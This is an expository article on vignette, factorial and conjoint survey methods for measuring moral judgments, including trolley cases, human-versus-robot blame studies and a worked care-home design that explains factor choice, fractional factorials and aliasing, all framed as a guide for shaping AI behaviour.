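# Vignette and Factorial Surveys of Moral Judgment as a Guide for AI Behavior

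## What vignette and factorial surveys are, and why AI researchers use them

In a vignette survey, people read short descriptions of hypothetical cases and judge each one. In a factorial survey, the researcher also varies several details of the case independently of one another to estimate how much each detail changes the judgment. Sociologists have used the method since the 1970s to study ideas about fair pay, welfare and criminal punishment. AI researchers use it to find out what people want a machine to do, to give the machine rules or training examples, and to score its moral judgments.

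In one vignette, Mr. Müller goes to a top-class restaurant that prohibits smoking, where nobody else is smoking. He will stay only long enough to drink a beer, and he normally smokes more than a pack a day. The case comes from Opp's 2002 study of how norms against smoking arise. Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring reprint it in their review of the method. *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) introduces the journal issue that opens with their review.

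Suppose respondents rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong it would be for Mr. Müller to light a cigarette in a restaurant that bans smoking. A second version differs only in that the restaurant permits smoking, and each respondent is randomly assigned one version. The two groups will then contain roughly the same mix of smokers and non-smokers, and of strict and lenient people. If ratings average 5.5 with the ban and 3.0 without it, the best estimate is that the ban adds 2.5 points. This comparison measures how the ban affects people's judgments, whether or not they could have reported the effect themselves, while asking them directly whether smoking bans matter to them would only give their opinions about bans.

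### The vocabulary of a design

A factor is a feature of the case that the researcher varies, and a level is one of the values it can take. Sociologists often call factors "dimensions", and political scientists call them "attributes". Wallander (2025), in *Making statistics meaningful*, gives a compact example from a course for master's students. One of the vignettes concerns Peter, a 42-year-old teacher and single parent who has several times lately become confused and behaved strangely after smoking cannabis. The students rated how severe his drug use was, from 1 to 7. Behind Peter stand nine factors. "Substance" has three levels (alcohol, cannabis, cocaine), socio-economic status has four, sex has two, and so on. Multiplying the numbers of levels gives every possible vignette:

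2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 12,960

No respondent will read all 12,960 vignettes, so researchers draw a sample from this full set, called the "vignette universe". The vignettes that one respondent sees are called a deck. Wallander's students each judged the same deck of 100.

Random assignment means that the levels each respondent sees are determined by chance rather than chosen by the respondent or the researcher. This lets researchers interpret the difference between two averages as causal. Random assignment is easy to confuse with random sampling, which concerns how respondents were selected for the study. A study of volunteers from a website can have perfect random assignment, in which case its estimates will be sound for those volunteers but may be wrong for everyone else.

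In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one level of a factor, and the analyst compares groups of people. In a within-subjects design, the level changes across the vignettes each person judges, so the analyst can compare that person's own answers. Within-subjects designs yield more data per respondent and control for some people's tendency to rate everything harshly. With enough vignettes, a researcher can even work out the rule a single person follows, as Wallander's students did with their own ratings. However, respondents can notice what is changing and may adjust their answers to look consistent or decent. A single study can vary some factors between subjects and others within subjects.

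All of these answers are stated preferences, which are what people say about hypothetical cases. Economists contrast them with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do in real cases.

### Rossi's factorial surveys

Jasso (2020), in *Factorial survey*, traces the method to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who suggested in comments on his doctoral student Peter Rossi's dissertation that respondents be shown vignettes of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi later combined this idea with the factorial experiment, in which an experimenter varies several causes at once in a planned way, and put the result inside an ordinary social survey. He and his colleagues published early applications from 1974 on.

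Rossi's vignettes use many fictitious cases to separate characteristics that tend to occur together in real life. A mother with little schooling, for example, is also more likely to be out of work and to have no savings, so a researcher who asks people about real families cannot easily tell which of these facts affects their judgments. When the US General Social Survey added vignettes on welfare in 1986, at Rossi's urging, its designers described young families by ten factors, among them the mother's education, the father's work, savings and current income. Smith (1986), in *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes*, counts 270,000 possible families after the designers ruled out a few impossible combinations. Each respondent read descriptions of seven of these families and three elderly women, and marked on a scale from $0 to $600 what each household's weekly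 income should be.

Rossi's school treats a judgment as the output of an equation. For the drug-use ratings it might begin:

severity = b₀ + b₁ × (cannabis) + b₂ × (cocaine) + b₃ × (single parent) + … + error

Each term in brackets equals 1 when the vignette has that feature and 0 when it does not, so b₁ is the average change in the rating when cannabis replaces alcohol. Jasso speaks of "equations-inside-the-head", but the phrase is best read as a model of the answers, because a good fit shows only that people rate vignettes as if they added up such terms. Jasso (2006) explains in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* that the same method can be used to study both beliefs about how things are and judgments about how they ought to be.

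Vignettes can estimate people's views without asking for them directly, as a study of pay in Austria shows. Most people asked whether women should earn as much as men for the same job will know the respectable answer. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, instead describe employees by gender, education, experience, industry and parental leave, and ask respondents to name a fair income for each one. Gender is a between-subjects factor, so each respondent reads only about men or only about women and has little chance of guessing the study's purpose. The other factors vary among the vignettes each respondent reads. The difference between the two groups' figures estimates the pay gap that people regard as fair, without anyone having to defend it. However, Verneuer-Emre and colleagues list how well vignettes protect against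 respectable answers among several questions on which the research is still partly inconclusive.

### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint analysis uses nearly the same design but developed separately. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) traces the name to the mathematical psychology of the 1960s, when R. Duncan Luce, Amos Tversky and others worked out when an overall evaluation can be split into the contributions of separate attributes. Marketing researchers took it up in the 1970s because it is much cheaper to have customers judge a car or a hotel on paper than to build several. Political scientists adopted it late, once computerized surveys could randomize every attribute for every respondent.

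In the usual political version of the design, respondents see a table with two profiles side by side. Bansak and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary Democratic candidates for the 2020 US presidential election, with age, occupation, military service, climate policy and other attributes drawn at random. Each respondent saw 15 tables, rated both candidates in each and chose one of them.

Making people choose reveals trade-offs that direct questions miss. Someone who is asked separately whether a candidate's experience and immigration policy matter can say yes to both. If they must choose between an experienced candidate whose policy they dislike and a novice whose policy they like, they have to give something up, and choices over many pairs show how much of one attribute people will trade for another. Simpler survey experiments cannot do this well either. If two versions of a text differ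 in several respects at once, the experimenter can measure only the combined effect of those differences. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) offered political scientists the fully randomized design as a remedy for this problem.

### Trolley cases and experimental philosophy

Philosophers had been varying cases by hand for some time. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where he will kill five workmen and one where he will kill a single workman. She compared him with a judge faced with rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a certain crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, so Foot asked why we say without hesitation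 that the driver should steer towards the one workman, when most of us would be appalled at the judge. Her answer was that the driver must injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure the fewest people. The judge, however, would be injuring someone in order to aid others, and she argued that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to bring aid.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) moves the choice from the driver to a passer-by. In its switch case, the driver has fainted, and the passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto the one man. If the passer-by does nothing, he injures nobody but lets five people die, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it. In her footbridge case, a bystander stands above the track next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley if the bystander pushed him over the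 rail. Pushing him would also kill one person to save five, but Thomson reports that everyone she asked said it would be wrong.

Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, stresses that the puzzle lies in comparing two cases with equal harms and opposite verdicts, rather than in a single tragic choice, because something other than the harm must explain the difference. Thomson looked for that explanation as an experimenter would, by altering the cases. To test whether the shove matters, she had the bystander wobble a low handrail instead, so that the man topples over, and found this no better. To test whether it matters that the five cannot be saved without the man's body, she bent the side track of the switch case back into a loop, so that here too the trolley stops only because it hits him, and judged that the bystander may still turn it.

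These thought experiments lacked a sample. A philosopher who writes "Everybody to whom I have put this case" is reporting the answers of an unknown number of people he or she happens to talk to. Experimental philosophers put such cases to larger groups of ordinary people and count the answers, which shows whether people outside philosophy share the judgments that the argument attributes to "we". Asking about cases can also reveal judgments that a question about principles would miss, since a person may agree that one should always save the greater number and then refuse to push the man. But the switch and footbridge cases differ in physical force, in whether the victim's body is needed and in where he stands, so a survey that uses only these two cases can't show which difference leads people to judge them differently. To find out, the researcher must vary those features separately, as Rossi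 did with the features of families.

### Three uses in AI

Vignettes let researchers ask what the public would accept in situations that nobody can stage, such as fatal crashes, and in those that an AI system may meet but that have not arisen yet. According to Treischl and Wolbring, one advantage of the method is that researchers can study interventions under public discussion without the cost and risk of carrying them out. Engineers can also use the answers directly, because they come as numbers and labels. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

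The least demanding use of these surveys is to describe what the public thinks. A claim such as "adults in this country would have a hospital's system favor younger patients" needs random assignment, a sample that represents those adults, and respondents who understood the task. In pretests of the American welfare vignettes, Smith found that respondents often misunderstood the task by marking how much aid a family should get when asked what its total income should be. Some therefore appeared to want poor families to have less than they already had. Even when a study meets all three requirements, Steiner and colleagues warn against generalizing from its particular factors, levels, wording and respondents to others.

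Using the same answers to program or train a system requires all of that and more. The judgments have to hold outside the survey, because the system will act on real people in cases full of details that no vignette mentioned. They should also be stable, since a rule built on answers that people would reverse next week hardly represents them. Developers also need a policy for handling disagreement. If half the respondents rate an act 1 and half rate it 7, the average of 4 is a view that nobody holds. And somebody has to argue that these people's judgments ought to govern the decision, which no survey result can establish. If the Austrian respondents had named lower fair incomes for women, for example, that would be a useful finding about prejudice, but a payroll system trained on the same figures would underpay women.

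Researchers who grade a language model by comparing its verdicts with human ones need a different kind of evidence. They need a human answer for each case, but factorial surveys are designed to estimate the effects of factors across many cases. In the 1986 welfare survey, 1,470 respondents each read seven vignettes about young families, which gives at most 10,290 ratings for 270,000 possible families. More than 96 percent of the families had no rating. An analyst can predict the missing ratings from the equation fitted to the others, but the language model's score then depends on that equation as well as on the public's answers. To grade individual verdicts, researchers need many ratings of each test case and a record of how much people disagreed about it.

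Even if nearly everyone surveyed agreed, a matching answer from a system would show only that it answers as people do. To call the answer correct, the grader needs a reason to think people are right, and their agreement is at best part of that reason. Thomson reported that no one she had asked thought it wrong for Foot's driver to turn the trolley. She was confident that it was also permissible for a bystander to turn it, but she later changed her mind about that.

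## Choosing whose action is judged and what judgment is recorded

Thomson asked whether a bystander may turn the trolley. A survey could instead ask whether he should turn it, how much blame he deserves if he does, what the respondent would do in his place, or what a robot at the switch should do. Each of these can be taken as asking whether the action is right, but people answer them differently. So before varying any detail of a case, researchers have to decide whose action respondents will judge and which judgment to record.

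### Permission, duty and blame

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of moral judgment. An evaluation is a judgment that something is good or bad. A norm judgment concerns what the rules permit, require or forbid. A wrongness judgment applies those rules to an intentional act. People who assign blame also consider the agent's reasons and whether the agent could have prevented the harm.

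In one experiment, 195 undergraduates read a trolley case in which a railway worker or an AI program either diverted the trolley or did not. They rated the behavior's morality, permissibility, wrongness and blameworthiness on 100-point sliders. On average, they blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32) and rated its behavior as less moral (53 against 62), whether or not it diverted the trolley. Their ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers would have concluded that people judge AI more harshly if they had asked only about blame, but would have found no significant difference if they had asked only about permissibility.

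People's answers about whether an act is permissible and whether the agent should do it can also conflict. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Of the 333 who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said the agent should do it. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case the duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it.

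Different survey questions inform different decisions about an AI system. Judgments of permissibility can set limits on what a system may do, but they don't determine which permitted option it should choose. Judgments about what an agent should do can guide that choice. Blame ratings help a company foresee how the public will react to an accident, but they are a poor guide to conduct because people often excuse acts they would never recommend. Respondents' answers about what they would do themselves are forecasts of their behavior, useful for simulating people or predicting sales. A developer who wants a rule to program should ask respondents about the rule itself.

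### Humans and robots facing the same choice

The mine train comes from *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots. In its two experiments with 316 people, respondents expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice the one miner. Later studies found the difference mainly in blame. Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, found that people judging a military dilemma applied the same norms to humans and AI but blamed them to different degrees. In *Who's to Blame?*, however, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that breaking a norm increased blame equally for humans and machines in vignettes about driving, medicine and military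 decisions.

In trolley cases, the option that saves more lives is also the one that requires action, so people may dislike a robot that stands still simply because it seems useless. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed this problem by making both options rescues. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. They ran seven randomized experiments, with 3,752 participants in all, and one open web survey.

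In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read about one lifeguard and one decision, and rated the decision on five seven-point items that the researchers averaged. They approved of the robot's decision 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunk boaters. For the human lifeguard the difference was only 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. People here preferred the robot that saved fewer, whereas the trolley studies had suggested that people want robots to save the greater number.

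Later experiments varied who was at fault. Among 912 English speakers, a robot that saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober boaters to drown scored 0.69 points lower on acceptability than a human who did the same. When the lifeguard saved two drunk boaters and left a sober fisherman, the gap was only 0.06. A Czech replication with 811 people found gaps of 0.76 and 0.40 in the same two cases. In the last experiment, with 915 people, the two parties were equally innocent or equally at fault. The robot scored 0.49 points lower than the human for saving one person, but about the same for saving two. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people are harsher on robots mainly when a decision breaks the most prominent norm in the case.

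A developer choosing between the two rescues would learn more from comparing the rescues than from comparing the lifeguards. Among the 912 English speakers, saving the innocent party instead of the guilty one raised acceptability by 2.32 points, more than three times the largest gap between human and robot. People preferred the same rescue from both kinds of lifeguard, so judgments of either would have led the developer to the same choice. To predict how angry people would be if a robot saved the guilty party, the developer would need judgments of robots.

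The machine's description also affects judgments. In one experiment, respondents disapproved more strongly when the drunk boaters were saved by an android that could think for itself than when they were saved by a human, but not when they were saved by a drone that only followed its programming. When the researchers swapped the two machines' descriptions, respondents judged both machines more harshly than the human. By contrast, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) found in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* that people judge machines more like humans when the machines seem more capable of planning and acting. Until researchers can explain this conflict, a survey about a particular AI system should describe that system rather than "a robot".

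The Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio ran the robot version as a survey on its website in 2020, and about 19,000 people answered. On average, respondents rated the acceptability of saving the sober fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 and of saving the two drunk boaters at 2.94. When a motor fault had caused the crash, the averages were 4.93 and 5.10. The survey cannot show that people judge robots differently from humans, because it had no human lifeguard and no random assignment. Everyone also saw the drunken version first.

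In the study's version with the motor fault, 36.5 percent gave the highest score to saving the fisherman and 38.6 percent gave it to saving the pair, which suggests that many people found both rescues fully acceptable. Asking them to choose one rescue would have hidden this. Unlike yes-or-no answers, ratings also record how strongly people feel, but someone must then decide what score counts as permission, such as whether an average of 4.93 means a robot may leave two people to drown.

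### Mentioning the engineers

Most vignettes about robots leave out the designers, and Chen and Xie studied whether that matters. They distinguish three possible targets for an AI system: how a human ought to act in a situation, how an AI ought to act in it, and how a designer ought to program an AI to act in it. Each respondent read one of four versions of the mine train case and answered two yes-or-no questions about diverting the train.

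| Whose action respondents judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers lowered the share who thought the robot should divert the train by 10.4 percentage points (p = 0.008). When respondents judged the engineers, the share was 13.4 points lower than for the plain robot. There is weaker evidence that people hold designers to a stricter standard than a human on the spot. The shares for the engineers were about 8 points lower than for the repairman on both questions, which is at the edge of statistical significance. The last two rows of the table are close together, so it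 may matter little whether people judge the engineers or a robot they know engineers have programmed.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object to making it a standing rule, or they may object to giving such a choice to a machine at all. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. A different rule might satisfy people who object to the standing rule, but no rule will satisfy those who object to letting a machine choose.

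In all four versions, about two-thirds or more of respondents wanted the train diverted. A developer who followed the majority would program the same behavior whichever target they chose. The choice of target would matter more if opinion were almost evenly split or if the developer needed very broad support. Even so, a survey meant to guide a real system should mention the system's designers, since the public will hear about them after the first accident. Chen and Xie did not specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people may judge the two differently.

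### Whether to use a machine at all

Some surveys ask whether a machine should make the decision at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies, which found that people generally don't want machines to make such decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind.

Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) ran a factorial survey for *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* with 578 German-speaking respondents, 74 percent of whom lived in Germany. In each vignette, a self-learning AI, a simple computer program or a human diagnosed cancer, made a hiring decision or checked facts for a newspaper. Other factors included the organization's place in a ranking, whether the result was good, whether the agent explained it, and whether the agent made more mistakes about people with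 a migration background. Each respondent rated six vignettes, which gave 3,468 ratings. The scale ran from 1, if using the agent seemed "extremely morally questionable", to 7, if it did not seem questionable at all.

Employing a human scored 1.17 points higher than using an AI, while the AI and the simple program did not differ significantly. A bad result lowered ratings by 1.10 points and bias lowered them by 1.05, while an explanation raised them by 0.53 and a top-ranked organization by 0.30. By these estimates, using an unbiased AI that gets a good result and provides an explanation is more acceptable than employing a biased human who gets a bad result and provides none. In separate analyses, bias lowered the ratings of humans by 1.74 points but those of AI by only 0.77.

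Those ratings concern the hospital's decision to use an AI without human supervision. They could help a hospital judge how the public would react to such a system, but not how the system should weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. Respondents also knew whether the patient had recovered or died, which a hospital cannot know when it decides whether to buy the system.

People's reluctance to use machines also depends on the machine's role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked about AI that only enforces rules others have already set, as when a company checks its suppliers for forced labor. Across five studies, consumers rated AI above humans in this role because they thought it less likely to have ulterior motives. A survey about "AI in moral matters" would not separate this role from making moral decisions.

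### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Research on self-driving cars has put several of these questions to the same people. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents, conducted in 2015. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

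In the third survey, 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. Even those with a family member on board rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But participants' median likelihood of buying a car, on a scale up to 100, was 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative and 50 for one that would protect its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy.

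Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing the option that leaves everyone worse off if all choose it. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but respondents did not want one. In the fifth survey, they rated the sacrifice as equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm. They were more willing to impose it by law on algorithms, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law might cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying a technology that prevents ordinary crashes.

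That warning relies on what people said about cars they could not yet buy, and the paper cautions that attitudes to such a new issue may change. Even if attitudes hold steady, the gap between the purchase answers and the morality answers is a problem. A manufacturer could accurately quote the purchase answers in favor of cars that protect their passengers, and a regulator could just as accurately quote the same public's morality answers against them.

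### From judging people to instructing machines

Developers who train a system on judgments of human behavior often assume that a machine should do whatever people think a human should do in the same position. The evidence supports this assumption in some cases but not others. Chen and Xie's respondents judged the repairman and the plain robot alike, and Bonnefon and colleagues found that people judged drivers and algorithms alike when asked about morality. But Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on sharing out scarce resources, in which people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit.

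Whether a judgment of a human driver can guide a self-driving car also depends on the reason for the judgment. People may forgive a driver who swerves to save her own child because she was terrified and had half a second to react. That excuse does not apply to the engineers who program a car, who have months to decide and are not afraid for their own child. But if people forgive her because they think parents are entitled to put their children first, a car owner might claim that the family car should be allowed to put the owner's children first too. A rating of the driver alone does not distinguish these reasons, so researchers have to vary the time pressure and the relationship, or ask respondents to explain.

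Judgments of blame transfer least well from humans to machines. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that requiring a machine to follow human norms does not give it a human's moral status or responsibility, and that punishment does not mean the same thing for a machine. A survey on liability should therefore ask explicitly about the manufacturer, the operator and the user. Even when a survey asks exactly the question its results will be used to answer, it does not settle whether the public's answer should decide the matter.

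For some systems, judgments of human actions are the right data. A chatbot that advises people on how to treat a friend needs data on what people expect of friends. Researchers must still ask people and models the same question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models favored fairness when asked what was right, but predicted that humans would favor loyalty. The models' own decisions matched their answers about what was right. Comparing those decisions with what people say they would do could make a difference between two questions look like a difference in values.

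| Intended use of the answers | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Set limits on what a system may do | "Is it permissible for this system, which the company's engineers designed, to do this?" (separately for each option) |
| Choose a rule to program | "Which rule should the engineers program for all cases of this kind?" |
| Decide whether to use a machine | "Is it acceptable for this hospital to use this system for this task?" (before respondents learn the result) |
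| Draft a law | "Should the law require every car to follow this rule?" |
| Predict sales or use | "Would you buy this car?" (with the price and the alternatives) |
| Foresee reactions to an accident | "How much blame do the manufacturer, the operator and the user each deserve?" |
| Train a system to advise people or judge their conduct | "What should this person do?" or "Was it wrong for this person to do this?" |
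| Simulate human behavior | "What would you do?" (checked against real conduct where possible) |
| Grade a language model against people | The same question, about the same agent and with the same response scale, for the people and the model |

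## Choosing the factors and selecting the vignettes

Suppose a care home uses an AI system to keep track of residents' medicine. The system detects that a resident has stopped taking hers, and it can either tell someone or keep quiet. Before the engineers write a rule for such cases, a researcher surveys the public. One vignette reads:

"An AI system designed by a company's engineers tracks medicine in a care home. It calculates a 95 percent chance that Mrs. Novak has stopped taking her heart tablets. Without them, she will probably need hospital treatment within a month. She understands this risk and has asked the system not to tell anyone. The system tells the nurse on duty."

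Respondents rate the system's action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researcher varies five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Risk to the resident | Low (some discomfort), medium (probable hospital treatment) or high (probable death) |
| A: request for secrecy | She has asked the system not to tell anyone (+) or has made no request (−) |
| B: mental capacity | She understands the risk (+) or cannot understand it because of dementia (−) |
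| C: person told | The nurse on duty (+) or her daughter (−) |
| D: system's certainty | 95 percent (+) or 60 percent (−) |

Risk has three levels and the other four factors have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 vignettes. The letters and signs will be useful when the researcher tries to use fewer vignettes.

### Finding the factors

Researchers usually start with more candidate factors than a vignette can hold. They draw these from theory, earlier studies and conversations with people who know the situation, who here would include nurses, residents and their families. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, took their factors from published frameworks of how people write with AI. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked whether using AI at work makes people less likely to seek help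 from colleagues. They kept only factors that workers or employers can control, so they left out the AI's tone, which depends largely on the company that provides the model. Interviews with six experts led them to add a type of task they had missed, seeking reassurance about one's work. Researchers can also narrow the list by asking people in a pilot survey which factors matter to them.

A survey meant to guide a system should also favor factors that the system can detect. If the care home's system has no information about residents' mental capacity, the engineers cannot write a rule that depends on it, however much it matters to respondents.

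Treischl and Wolbring cite a rule of thumb from Katrin Auspurg and Thomas Hinz's textbook that about seven factors is a good number. Respondents may ignore some factors if there are many more, and may get bored or guess what the study is about if there are very few. Treischl and Wolbring call the number rough because it depends on the topic, the respondents and the length of the survey.

### What a missing factor does to the conclusions

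The care-home design leaves out why the resident stopped taking her medicine. She may have decided that the side effects were worse than the illness, or she may have forgotten. The survey therefore cannot show how much the reason matters. The omission also distorts the estimates for the other factors, because respondents guess the reason from those factors. They will probably assume that a resident who understands the risk stopped on purpose and that a resident with dementia forgot.

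Suppose respondents assume the decision was deliberate for 80 percent of the residents who have mental capacity and 20 percent of those who lack it, and rate telling someone as 2 points less acceptable when the decision was deliberate. Their assumptions then create a gap of (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.2 points between the two groups of residents, and the estimated effect of mental capacity includes all of it. Random assignment does not prevent this, because respondents make the assumption after reading the vignette. If the engineers programmed in the whole capacity effect and then made a separate allowance for deliberate decisions, the system would count whether the decision was deliberate twice.

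Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, whose work Treischl and Wolbring review, call the missing condition "information equivalence", meaning that respondents who read different levels of a factor still believe the same things about everything else. Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Encouraging respondents to think of the scenario as abstract did not work. Stating the missing details helped, but only for the details stated. Telling respondents that chance had determined the factor's level worked best, but few people would believe that a lottery decided which residents asked for secrecy.

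The care-home researcher could instead state the same reason in every vignette. If every resident had forgotten, respondents could no longer infer different reasons, but the results would apply only to residents who forgot. A request for secrecy might matter much more when the resident had chosen to stop. Since the system will meet both kinds of resident, making the reason a sixth factor would be better, though it doubles the number of vignettes to 96. The researcher cannot do this for every missing detail, so some background has to stay constant.

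### Setting the levels

The size of a factor's effect depends on how far apart its levels are. If "high risk" meant a probable fall instead of probable death, risk would change the ratings less. A finding that risk matters more than secrecy would therefore hold only for the levels in this survey. The levels should cover the range of cases the system will encounter and differ enough for respondents to notice.

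A factor with two levels shows whether ratings change between them, but not where. The care-home survey cannot show whether the system should speak up when it is 80 percent certain, because respondents read only about 60 and 95 percent certainty. With three levels of risk, the researcher can at least see whether acceptance rises steadily or jumps only when the resident might die. Fang and colleagues treated each of their four factors about the use of AI as a scale but showed respondents only a high and a low level. They found that people more often want writers to disclose that they used AI when the writers copied its text almost unchanged, but they cannot say how much copying it takes for people to want disclosure.

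### Removing impossible combinations

All 48 care-home vignettes describe something that could happen, since a resident with dementia can still ask for secrecy. If the researcher added a factor for whether the resident has living relatives, 24 of the resulting 96 vignettes would have to be removed, because the system could not tell the daughter of a woman without relatives. Schenk and colleagues reduced their 432 combinations to 384 by removing those in which a human had a serial number instead of a name. Chow and colleagues fully combined their factors in 32 vignettes with AI and wrote four separate ones without it, because coworkers cannot watch a worker use AI if the worker uses none.

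Each removal makes some factors depend on one another. In the enlarged care-home design, every resident in the daughter vignettes has relatives, but half of those in the nurse vignettes have none. A simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of who is told with the effect of having relatives, so the researcher should compare nurse and daughter only among residents who have relatives.

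Implausible cases are a problem even when they are logically possible. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, in *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität*, found that implausible cases and complex vignettes led respondents to base their judgments on fewer factors. The judgments stayed just as consistent, so a consistency check would have missed the problem. A respondent who considers only the risk, for example, can still be perfectly consistent.

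Researchers shouldn't remove a combination just because it is rare, since rare combinations help separate the effects of features that usually occur together. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept unrealistic combinations of occupation, experience and salary in a survey on fair wages.

### Using every vignette or only half

A design that uses every possible vignette is called a full factorial. The care-home researcher can divide the 48 vignettes into six decks of eight and randomly assign 50 of 300 respondents to each deck. This produces 300 × 8 = 2,400 ratings, or 50 per vignette. The factors are uncorrelated, and the researcher can estimate every interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, a request for secrecy may affect ratings only if the resident understands the risk.

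To use fewer vignettes, the researcher can keep only those in which the signs of A, B, C and D multiply to a plus. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABCD and call it the defining relation, with I standing for a column of pluses. Eight of the 16 combinations remain:

| Secrecy (A) | Capacity (B) | Person told (C) | Certainty (D) | A × B | C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + |
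| + | + | − | − | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | − | − |
| + | − | − | + | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | − | − |
| − | + | − | + | − | − |
| − | − | + | + | + | + |
| − | − | − | − | + | + |

With three levels of risk, this half fraction has 24 vignettes. If the same 300 respondents are split evenly across three decks of eight, each vignette gets 100 ratings.

The last two columns show what the researcher has lost. An analyst uses the A × B column to estimate the interaction between secrecy and capacity, and the C × D column to estimate the one between the person told and the system's certainty. Because the columns are identical, no analysis can tell the two interactions apart. Statisticians call such effects confounded, or aliased. The defining relation gives the full list. Multiply both sides by a letter, and drop any letter that appears twice, since a sign times itself is always plus:

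A = BCD, B = ACD, C = ABD, D = ABC

AB = CD, AC = BD, AD = BC

For every factor except risk, the main effect (the factor's average effect) is aliased with a three-way interaction, which researchers usually assume to be small. The six two-way interactions among these factors are aliased in pairs. Risk is not in the defining relation, so its main effect and its two-way interactions with the other factors are not aliased with any of these effects.

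Aliased interactions can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a request for secrecy really lowers acceptance by 2 points when the resident understands the risk and has no effect when she doesn't. Suppose also that respondents want the system to be fairly sure before it alarms the family, so higher certainty raises acceptance by 2 points when the system tells the daughter but has no effect when it tells the nurse.

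Among residents with capacity, the half fraction combines the daughter with 95 percent certainty only when the resident made no request. Half of the vignettes without a request therefore get 2 extra points, which raises their average by 1, so the request appears to lower acceptance by 3 points instead of 2. Among residents without capacity, the extra points fall on vignettes with a request, so the request appears to raise acceptance by 1 point. A researcher who assumed that the person told and the certainty do not interact would conclude that people are more willing to accept the system telling someone when a resident with dementia has asked it not to. If the researcher had used the 24 discarded vignettes instead, the request would appear to lower acceptance by 1 point in both groups, and capacity would seem to make no difference to the request's effect.

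The care-home researcher has no reason to take this risk. Both designs yield 1,200 ratings with a request for secrecy and 1,200 without, so they estimate the request's average effect about equally well. The half fraction would help only a researcher who needed more ratings of each vignette, for instance to grade a language model's verdicts on individual cases.

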